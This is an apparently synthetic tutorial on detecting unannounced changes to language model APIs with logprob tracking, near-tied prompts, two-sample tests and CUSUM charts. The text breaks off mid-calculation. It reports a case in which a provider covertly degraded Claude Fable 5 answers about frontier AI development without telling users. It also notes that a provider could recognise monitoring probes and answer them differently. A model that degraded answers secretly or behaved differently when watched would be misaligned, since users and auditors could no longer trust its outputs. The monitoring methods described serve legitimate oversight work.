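# Detecting silent updates to language model APIs with CUSUM and binary segmentation

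## What a silent update is and what detecting one involves

A silent update is an unannounced change that alters the distribution of a language model's outputs while the model's name stays the same. A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Many of the strongest models run only on their developer's or a hosting company's computers. Customers reach them through an application programming interface (API), an internet address where a program sends requests and gets answers, and cannot inspect the models themselves. But an outsider can send the same questions repeatedly, turn the answers into a series of numbers, and look for a change in the series. Two standard statistical tools for this, both older than language models, are the CUSUM chart and binary segmentation.

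A request to a language model API contains a model name, a prompt and a few settings. The response contains the text and, at some endpoints, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens (logprobs). An endpoint is one model name served by one provider at one API address, so the same model bought from two companies counts as two endpoints. Providers typically offer version-pinned names, which signal that the model will stay the same. Developers rely on that signal to avoid regressions in their applications, researchers rely on it to reproduce experiments, and regulators rely on it when they assess a model once and assume that the API keeps serving it (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

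One name can also refer to different models at the same time. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while its coding product Codex kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI described the split in *GPT-5.6* (2026), so this update was not silent.

### What can change behind a fixed name

The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine the model's probabilities. A provider can train them further, replace them or quantise them. Quantising means storing each number with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run and shifts its probabilities slightly.

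Other changes leave the weights alone. The system prompt is text that the provider places before the user's message, and adding a sentence to it can change answers on a whole topic. A safety filter is a separate classifier that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. The reasoning budget controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers, and increasing it can improve or worsen the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports in a correction that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than at the maximum.

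Routing decides which machine, and sometimes which variant of the model, handles a request. Chauvin and colleagues mention that a provider might use lighter models at peak hours. Providers also routinely change the compilers and numerical routines that serve the model, and the chips they run on. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports significant optimisations at every major layer, from the models to the software that runs them.

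All of these look the same to an outsider, who sees only a shift in the answers. Chauvin and colleagues therefore don't try to tell the sources apart when they test for a change, since any systematic difference can spoil an experiment or break an application. If a provider moves a model to new machines and the distribution of answers stays the same, the move is not a silent update in the sense used here.

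### Documented cases

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spent a few hours bringing up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, in a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The change had circumvented xAI's code review for prompts, the company said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) noted, and Chauvin and colleagues count a third incident that year, which xAI attributed to a bad update.

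The modified prompt belonged to the bot on X, however, so a probe (a fixed prompt sent repeatedly to monitor an endpoint) aimed at xAI's API might not have detected the change. Similarly, in spring 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about its tool Claude Code to changes in the product. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), those changes did not alter the API or the weights.

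Anthropic's trouble of the previous summer did reach the API. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report, one bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September 2025, with a greater impact from 29 August. A separate bug affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The engineering postmortem, as InfoQ (2025) summarised it, described three overlapping faults:

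- a routing error connected with the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which in the worst hour, on 31 August, hit 16% of Sonnet 4 requests;
- a misconfiguration of servers running on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which corrupted some output;
- a compiler fault in the step that picks out the most probable tokens.

Anthropic opened its incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first bug began, and thanked users whose reports had helped to isolate the causes. It also denied ever degrading quality on purpose. The model's answers could not have confirmed or refuted this, but intent doesn't matter for detection, because an accidental, unannounced change to the outputs is also a silent update. This case fits the definition best among the public ones.

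Claude Fable 5 is a less clear case of a silent update. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, its system card disclosed that the company would weaken answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, without telling the user. According to the original wording, which Willison (2026) preserved, it would do this through modified prompts, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activations) and a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic said this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. After an outcry from researchers, the company apologised within about a day.

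In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it made its original choice for speed. It explained that users can probe visible safeguards, so these must be robust, which takes time. Flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps now openly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. On the API, Anthropic blocks them by default and returns a reason.

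The limits were hidden from the person making a request, but they were in place from launch. In those first days, comparing the endpoint with its own past would have shown no change, because there was no earlier, unrestricted Fable 5. Monitoring over time can detect limits that a provider adds later, but not those already present in the baseline, the period used to represent the unchanged model.

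These cases are public because users complained or the provider published an explanation, so they provide little evidence of how often endpoints change. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found likely changes at several providers.

### Why identical requests get different answers

If a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, a silent update would be easy to detect by storing the answer, sending the prompt again the next day, and comparing the two answers. This method fails for two reasons.

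One is deliberate. The model computes a score $z_i$ (a logit) for each token $i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, $T$:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1. The software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the top token approaches 100%. A caller can therefore remove most of this randomness if the API lets them set the temperature.

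The other cause remains even at temperature zero. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of an addition can affect the result. A machine that kept three significant digits would compute 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it worked from left to right, and as 101 if it added the two small numbers first. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can change how they do the arithmetic for any one request. Successive requests may also run on different chips.

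The resulting differences in the scores are usually tiny. They matter when two tokens are almost tied, because they then determine which token scores higher, and every later token depends on that choice. The fluctuation is directly visible in the logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the logprob of a given token fluctuated around its average.

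A different answer is therefore no evidence of a different model, so a detector has to compare distributions of answers. Chauvin and colleagues define two APIs (or one API at two times) as equivalent only if their answers have the same distribution for every possible prompt. No finite set of probes can establish this equivalence. Probes can show that a distribution has changed for the prompts they contain, but detecting no change is weaker evidence that nothing has changed for other prompts.

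### The change-point problem

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) treats detection as a hypothesis test between an initial period and a later one. The null hypothesis is that the model is the same in both. The test can report a change that did not happen or miss one that did. This works well when the user already knows which two periods to compare. Someone who monitors an endpoint for months does not know where to split the series, which makes detection a change-point problem.

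In the simplest case, the measurements $X_1, X_2, \dots, X_n$ follow a distribution $F_0$ up to and including an unknown time $\tau$, the change point, and a different distribution $F_1$ after it. A series may also have no change point, or several. For Sonnet 4 in 2025, Anthropic's dates for the first bug alone imply three change points: the bug started on 5 August, worsened on 29 August and ended on 4 September.

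A monitor might send 200 fixed prompts to one endpoint once a day and record the share of correct answers. If each answer independently had an 80% chance of being right, the daily share would average 80% with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. Subtracting the baseline mean from each day's share and dividing by the baseline standard deviation gives a standardised score, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as long as the model stays the same.

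Suppose a fault like Anthropic's routing error affects 16% of requests all day and cuts the chance of a right answer on those requests from 80% to 60%. The daily share of right answers falls by 3.2 points, so the mean score drops from 0 to about −1.1. An unchanged model would produce a score that low roughly one day in eight, so a detection method has to combine evidence from many days.

Such a series can be tested for changes sequentially or offline. CUSUM charts work sequentially, checking after each new score whether the distribution has changed yet, using only the scores so far. Binary segmentation works offline. It uses a finished record to estimate when the distribution changed, with data on both sides of any candidate date, and can return several dates.

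Suppose that the provider swaps the model on the evening of day 60, after that day's probes, so that $\tau = 60$. The monitor raises a false alarm on day 23, before anything has changed. The user resets the chart, and it alarms again on day 66. The detection delay is six days, or six scores from the new model. On day 100 the user runs an offline method over the whole record, and it places the change after day 57, so the localisation error is three days. Delay and localisation error measure different things. The date of an alarm is a poor estimate of the date of the change because evidence must build up first, but an offline analysis can go back and correct for that.

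A monitor that requires less evidence before raising an alarm detects real changes sooner but raises more false alarms. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length (ARL), the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Testing each day's score separately at the 5% level gives an ARL of 20 days, which is far too short for a monitor meant to run all year.

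### What "sparse" can mean

The word "sparse" turns up in this field for several unrelated difficulties, which call for different remedies.

A rare behaviour is one that occurs in at most a few per cent of answers. If an endpoint refuses 1% of requests, 200 prompts a day yield two refusals on average. If the rate doubled, the average would rise to four, but an unchanged model also produces four or more refusals about one day in seven.

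Thin sampling means few queries per round or long gaps between rounds. Using ten prompts a day instead of 200 makes the daily average about four and a half times as noisy. With weekly rounds, the scores alone can show only which week a change happened in. Thin sampling can also miss short episodes entirely. A single daily round of probes would probably have missed the Grok incident of May 2025, which lasted a few hours.

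A sparse change moves only a few of the many quantities a monitor measures. If five of the 200 prompts go from always right to always wrong while the rest stay the same, the daily share of correct answers drops by 2.5 points, which is less than one standard deviation. Anyone watching those five prompts would see the change at once, but watching all 200 separately creates 200 chances of a false alarm each day.

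If Anthropic had introduced the Fable 5 limits midway, they would have been an extremely sparse change, affecting 0.03% of traffic. A set of 200 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use would have had about a 6% chance of including even one affected request, and sending the same 200 prompts every day would not have raised that chance.

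## Choosing what to measure

CUSUM charts and binary segmentation work on numbers, so a monitor must first reduce each round of answers to a score. The choice of score determines which changes the monitor can detect and how much a year of monitoring costs.

The running example uses a task score, the share of 200 prompts that the model answers correctly. Most published alternatives are two-sample tests, which compare one set of answers with another. To produce a series from such a test, the user stores a large sample of baseline answers, measures how far each new round of answers is from that sample, and uses the distance as the day's score. The distance tends to rise however the model has changed, whereas accuracy can go up or down after an update.

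### Task scores

The main advantage of task scores is that a drop in accuracy means something to users, but some real changes barely move them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with copies quantised to eight bits. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its quantised copy 77.84%. A typical MMLU gap of 0.3 points is about a ninth of the day-to-day noise in the running example. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the quantised Llama 3 70B scored higher than the original, with 33.2% against 29.6%. One of the larger gaps was on competition mathematics, where quantisation lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 20.4% to 15.2%.

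Task scores are also expensive because the prompts are long and a precise estimate takes many of them. According to Chauvin and colleagues, DailyBench ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Fixed or fresh prompts

The noise in a task score depends on whether the monitor sends the same prompts every day. Suppose that the model answers prompt $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, that the answers are independent, and that the $p_i$ average $\bar p$. With $n$ fixed prompts, the variance of the daily share of right answers is

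$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i) \;=\; \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n} \;-\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the binomial formula. The second removes the differences in difficulty between prompts, which add no noise because they stay the same from day to day.

In the extreme case, the model always passes half of the 200 prompts and always fails the other half. The score is then exactly 50% every day, but the binomial formula still gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A user who relied on the formula would dismiss a three-point drop as chance, even though six prompts that had always passed were now failing.

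A less extreme mix still makes a large difference. If the model always gets 150 prompts right and gets each of the other 50 right one time in five, the average is 80%, as in the running example, but the standard deviation is 1.4 points instead of 2.8. A drop of 3.2 points is then 2.3 standard deviations instead of 1.1. The standard deviation should therefore come from repeated baseline rounds. If these rounds show no variation, the standardised score has a zero denominator and is undefined, so the user has to fall back on a rule such as investigating any prompt that flips.

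The binomial formula is correct when the monitor draws 200 fresh prompts each day from a large pool, because the mix of easy and hard prompts then varies too. This variation adds noise, but fresh prompts cover more of the pool over time. A fixed set that misses a rare fault will keep missing it. If a fault affects one prompt in 1,000, each day's 200 fresh prompts have an 18% chance of including an affected one, and a month's prompts will almost certainly include at least one. However, a single wrong answer among 200 would hardly change that day's score, so fresh prompts help detect such faults only if the user also examines individual answers.

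Fixed prompts also let the user compare results prompt by prompt. If an update corrects the answers to ten prompts and breaks the answers to ten others, the overall score doesn't change. In their test on task scores, Chauvin and colleagues asked each question several times in each period and averaged the absolute changes in accuracy on each question, so that gains and losses could not cancel.

### Text features

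Open-ended answers have no right or wrong, but they have measurable properties. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, asked five OpenAI models for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They computed features of each text, including its word count, sentiment and range of vocabulary, and compared the distribution of each feature in two collections with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. If $F_1(x)$ is the share of texts in one collection with at most $x$ words, and $F_2(x)$ is the same share in the other, the test statistic is the largest gap between them:

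$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

A comparison of average lengths would miss an update that made short answers shorter and long ones longer. $D$ would pick it up.

Word count worked best. To find the method's limits, Dima and colleagues mixed texts from text-davinci-003 with texts from its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, to make pairs of collections that differed in only a few per cent of their texts. With 11,000 texts per collection, word count distinguished 97% of the pairs that differed by 3%, but none that differed by 2%. With 22,000, it distinguished 84% of the pairs that differed by 2%.

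Few monitors can collect samples that large. At the 5% level, two collections of $n$ texts each differ significantly when $D$ exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. This threshold is 1.8 percentage points for 11,000 texts and 13.6 points for 200. A daily sample of 200 answers could reveal a switch to a model whose answers are clearly longer or shorter, but it would miss most subtler updates. OpenAI had retired four of the five models by January 2024, so these sensitivities may not apply to current models.

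In another experiment, closer to the Grok incident, Dima and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B telling the model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The book reviews it wrote still read normally, but their average sentiment across 3,000 reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. Oddly, a matching sentence about the "brightest and happiest" model also lowered the average, to 0.48, so a shift in a text feature can show that something has changed without showing what.

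Quantisation has little detectable effect on a model's writing style. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell full-precision output from eight-bit output, using 10,000 texts from each version of a model. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance.

### Whole answers

A user who doesn't know in advance which feature will change can compare complete answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a measure of similarity $k(y,y')$ between two answers to the same prompt. They chose the number of positions at which the two answers have the same token. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of answers in the two periods, then

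$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The MMD is the sum of the average similarities within each period minus twice the average similarity across periods. Suppose a model that always answered "A" starts answering "A" and "B" equally often. Two old answers always match, two new ones match half the time, and an old and a new one match half the time, so the MMD is 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. For an unchanged model it would be zero, apart from sampling error.

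In simulations, Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens, with an average of ten answers per snippet. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made. The test separated nearly all pairs of different models every time, though its power fell to about 75% for some close relatives in the Llama family. In summer 2024, they audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 had output distributions that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

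Cai and colleagues got weaker results from the same statistic. Its power to detect quantised versions of three smaller models stayed below 20%. It did better on two 70-billion-parameter models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an unchanged model. This seriously limits its use for detecting faults such as Anthropic's routing error, which affected less than 20% of requests even at its peak.

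### First-token logprobs

All the measures so far use only the sampled tokens. Counting samples is an inefficient way to estimate a probability. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a probability of 51% from one of 50% at the 5% significance level, a user needs about 39,000 responses from each period. A logprob gives the probability in a single response, apart from small fluctuations caused by the servers.

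Chauvin and colleagues built a test on this, which they call logprob tracking. It works as follows:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token of output, together with the logprobs of the most likely tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of these. Repeat until there are $N = 10$ responses from each period.
2. If a token appears in some responses but not in others, fill each gap with the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing value cannot be higher.
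3. For each token $i$, compute its average logprob in each period, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
4. Average the absolute differences over all $n_{\text{tok}}$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If three tokens average −0.40, −1.60 and −3.00 in the baseline and −0.45, −1.50 and −3.03 later, the absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.03, and $S$ is 0.06.

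A permutation test then checks whether 0.06 is larger than chance would usually produce. The test assumes that responses from the two periods are interchangeable if the model has not changed. It pools the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, recomputes $S$, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an $S$ at least as large as the observed one. The assumption may fail when all ten responses in a period come from the same busy hour.

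### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues needed models that had changed by known, small amounts. They created TinyChange, a collection of 58 variants of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some variants for 1 to 512 more steps on real conversations with GPT-4. In others, they removed a fraction of the weights (pruning), from one in 1,024 up to all of them, or added random noise to every weight. To imitate a busy server, they mixed the logprob prompts with unrelated requests.

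They compared each original model with itself 1,000 times, and each variant with its original 1,000 times. They summarised each method by its AUC, the probability that a comparison with a changed model gives a larger statistic than a comparison with an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Method | Prompts and output | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
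|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 1 prompt, 1 token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 100 prompts, 5 tokens each | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, 50 tokens each | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the MMLU questions overlap widely, so the overall AUC is weak evidence that logprobs are more sensitive. The advantage is clearer for small changes. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when pruning had removed one weight in 1,024. The MMLU questions reached it only when pruning had removed one in 16, and Model Equality Testing only when it had removed half. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices. One LoRA step moved the weights of the smallest model about 1/3,000 as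 far as one ordinary step.

The costs assume hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices, with one call per prompt each hour. The AUC figures come from tests with ten responses per prompt on each side, and collecting ten new responses every hour would make every method cost ten times as much. At the same prices, the 200 daily prompts in the running example would cost about $28 a year if they were as short as the MMLU questions.

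A detector with a high AUC can still be unusable as a monitor, because AUC averages performance over all thresholds, including lenient ones that produce many false alarms. An hourly test that wrongly flags 1% of comparisons would raise about 88 false alarms a year, so performance at very strict thresholds matters most, and it is hard to infer from the overall AUC.

The method also requires the provider to return logprobs. Of 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, 164 (23%) did so. Providers can also withdraw or restrict the feature. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A test of only the first token would also miss an update that affects only later tokens, such as one that makes answers end sooner. Where the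 method works, it is cheap enough to run at scale, and Chauvin and colleagues used it for their survey of 189 endpoints.

### Near-tied prompts

Most endpoints return only text. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie, or nearly tie, as the most likely first token of the answer.

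Suppose two tokens have exactly equal scores and an update raises one of them by 0.02. That token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5% at temperature 1, which is practically invisible, but from 50% to 88% at temperature 0.01, where a handful of answers may be enough to show the change. If one token had led by a full point, the same update would not show even at temperature 0.01, because the leading token would win practically every time before and after it.

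Chauvin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a small change in the weights. With a given number of answers, this ratio determines how often the best possible test misses a small change of a given size. When only two tokens are in play, their general formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of one of the tokens, $T$ is the temperature, and $d$ is the rate at which the change in the weights moves the gap between the two scores. Let $k$ be the number of tokens that share the highest score. The theorem describes what happens as $T$ approaches zero:

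- if $k = 1$, the SNR goes to zero, and small changes become undetectable;
- if $k \geq 2$, the SNR goes to infinity for almost every direction in which the weights can change.

They call this a phase transition because, as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity vanishes if one token leads but grows without limit if the top tokens tie. In the two-token formula, lowering the temperature always increases $1/T^2$. When one token leads by a gap $g$, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-g/T}$, which more than cancels that increase at low temperatures. When the tokens tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter, so the ratio keeps growing with $1/T^2$.

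Two tokens should almost never have exactly equal scores, but rounding and the varying arithmetic of busy servers create many ties in practice. Trial and error is enough to find them. Chauvin and colleagues sent very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, kept those that produced more than one answer, and then collected 50 answers to each of these as a baseline. If a prompt splits evenly between two tokens, the three initial tries will produce both tokens 75% of the time.

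The test that follows from their theory reports a change if any token occurs in the baseline answers but not in the new ones, or vice versa. It will almost never miss an update that turns a two-way tie into a single answer. But it needs more than a few new answers to avoid false alarms. If a prompt's answers still split evenly between two tokens, three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, and the test will wrongly report a change.

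Their experiments used five prompts with three new answers each, and they therefore used a graded measure, the total variation distance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares. If a prompt's old answers were split evenly between two tokens, the distance over three new answers averages 0.25 when the model hasn't changed and equals 0.5 when the model always returns the same token. The average over five such prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.065 on an unchanged model, so an update that reduces all five to one token each raises it by nearly four standard deviations. This average is a good daily score to chart, provided the user compares it with its baseline level and not with zero.

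On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly monitoring that cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. The $2.20 covers all 15 of B3IT's requests every hour, and logprob tracking with ten requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, so the price gap between these two methods is smaller than in the headline figures.

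Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 candidate prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the candidates raised this to 76%, and paying for some reasoning text on models that cannot skip it raised it to 78%. About two thirds of the endpoints had five border inputs, the preferred number for the method. The search was impossible on two endpoints because the models reasoned before answering and the API hid the reasoning, including its first token.

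Live monitoring used a separate, earlier set of endpoints. Of the 93 candidates, 53 had a border input, and Chauvin and colleagues queried these daily for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four. Eight endpoints met this rule. The provider Together AI had publicly explained one of the eight changes, announcing that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different, newer one.

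B3IT's border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so after a real update the user may have to search again and start a new series. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a fixed set of ordinary prompts for all endpoints and updates. B3IT's theorem also concerns temperatures approaching zero, but Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many endpoints behave differently at exactly zero, for reasons that remain unclear. If the variation at zero comes mainly from the servers, a change in their load might shift the answers even when the model stays the same.

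### Sensitivity and relevance

A more sensitive measure is not always more useful, because it can pick up changes that don't affect anyone's application, such as a logprob shift caused by new chips or a faster numerical routine. Chauvin considers small changes acceptable as long as providers disclose them, so that users can check their own applications. A sensitive measure can also miss changes that matter to users. If a provider tightened a safety filter for medical questions, the first token after "x" would probably stay the same.

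Gao and colleagues tested how well the MMD, a general distance, predicts a difference that users would care about. They compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints and model versions with the difference in the share of programming problems solved. The correlation was moderate ($R^2 = 0.39$). Some pairs had a large MMD but almost no difference in accuracy, often because both solved fewer than 10% of the problems and failed in different ways.

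People who audit model resellers face a related choice, because they want to catch a cheaper substitute without accusing an honest reseller. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed their test to tolerate the many legitimate ways that honest providers serve the same model. It met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints they tried. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flags a different base model but hardly responds to a change in temperature.

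Other audits are cheap but more sensitive to configuration changes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that models tend to favour characteristic answers when asked for a "random" number or word, and that one-token answers can identify them without logprobs. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. An audit took 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But for some models, even a minor change to the system prompt or sampling settings made the test reject an endpoint that was serving the right model.

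That is a false alarm for an auditor looking for substitutes, but a correct detection for someone monitoring silent updates. An audit that deliberately ignores such changes could have missed the Grok incident. The measure therefore has to depend on which changes the user wants to know about.

Users can track two series. Chauvin and colleagues suggest tracking logprobs first and investigating more thoroughly when a change is detected. Alongside this, a smaller set of prompts from the user's own application can catch changes that matter but don't affect the first token. The 200-prompt score in the running example belongs to this second series. It is less sensitive than the single-token methods, but it works on any endpoint that returns text, and users can interpret a drop.

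All of these measures depend on the provider treating probes like any other request. A provider could recognise a prompt that arrives every hour in identical form and answer it with the original model, as Cai and colleagues point out for well-known benchmarks. Accidental faults such as Anthropic's don't involve such evasion. A user who suspects it can use fresh prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, which are harder to single out than a fixed set but add noise.

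## Running a CUSUM chart on the series

A CUSUM chart keeps a running total of the evidence for a change in the daily scores and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Ewan Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Walter Shewhart's older charts test each measurement separately, so they work for large shifts but can miss a small, lasting one for weeks.

### The sum and its reset

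Assume first that the user knows the distribution of the scores both before a change (density $f_0$) and after it (density $f_1$). The log-likelihood ratio of a score $x$ is

$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

A score's log-likelihood ratio, $\log(f_1/f_0)$, is positive if the score is more likely under the changed model ($f_1$) than under the original ($f_0$). The CUSUM chart in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) relies on this ratio having a negative average before the change and a positive average after it. The average after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(f_1\|f_0)$, which measures how much evidence of the change one score supplies on average.

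If the change came after day $\nu$, the evidence for it on day $n$ is the sum of the ratios from day $\nu+1$ to day $n$. The user doesn't know $\nu$, so the chart uses whichever date makes the evidence strongest:

$$W_n = \max_{0\le\nu\le n}\ \sum_{t=\nu+1}^{n}\ell(X_t)$$

For $\nu = n$ the sum is empty and equals zero, which stands for "no change yet". A new score adds the same amount to every existing sum, so the largest of them stays the largest, and its only new competitor is the empty sum. The whole calculation therefore shrinks to one line:

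$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\ W_{n-1}+\ell(X_n)\bigr),\qquad W_0=0$$

The chart resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. A negative total means the scores since the best candidate date favour the unchanged model, and those scores should not count against a change that begins the next day. The chart raises an alarm on the first day that $W_n$ reaches a threshold $a$.

For normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, whose mean moves from 0 to $\delta$, the ratio is $\ell(z)=\delta(z-\delta/2)$. Dividing by $\delta$ gives the usual form of the chart:

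$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t-k),\qquad k=\delta/2,\qquad \text{alarm when } S_t\ge h$$

So $k$ is half the shift the user wants to catch, and $h$ is $a/\delta$. This form detects increases, but the user in the running example is worried about a fall in accuracy, so from here on $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations the day's score is below the baseline mean.

Without the reset, a long quiet period would delay detection. With $k=0.5$ and an unchanged model, the plain sum falls by half a unit a day on average and stands near −50 after 100 days. If the mean then shifted by one standard deviation, the sum would take another 100 days to return to zero.

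### A short series by hand

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a simulated series. The first seven values come from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and the rest from one whose mean is higher by about 1.3 standard deviations. With $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, the standardised values give these totals:

| Observation | $z_t$ | $z_t-k$ | $S_t$ |
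|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | −2.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | −1.45 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.91 |

The chart raises an alarm at observation 12, the fifth after the change. No single value would have revealed the change, and the largest, 2.14, came before it. That value raised the total to 2.13, but the next three brought it back almost to zero.

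The last zero also gives a rough date for the change, because the largest sum starts there. Here it falls at observation 1, six observations too early.

### The running example

The running example uses the same settings, $k=0.5$ and $h=5$. The chart is then tuned to a shift of one standard deviation, which is 2.8 percentage points of accuracy if the binomial formula holds. David Siegmund's approximation gives the average time to an alarm. If the scores have mean $\mu$, let $\Delta=\mu-k$ be the average daily step and let $b=h+1.166$. Then

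$$\mathrm{ARL}(\mu)\approx\frac{e^{-2\Delta b}+2\Delta b-1}{2\Delta^2}$$

For $\Delta=0$ the formula becomes $b^2$. The chart's total moves in daily jumps, so it usually passes the threshold instead of landing exactly on it. The constant 1.166 corrects for this.

With no change, $\mu=0$, so $\Delta=-0.5$ and $2\Delta b=-6.166$:

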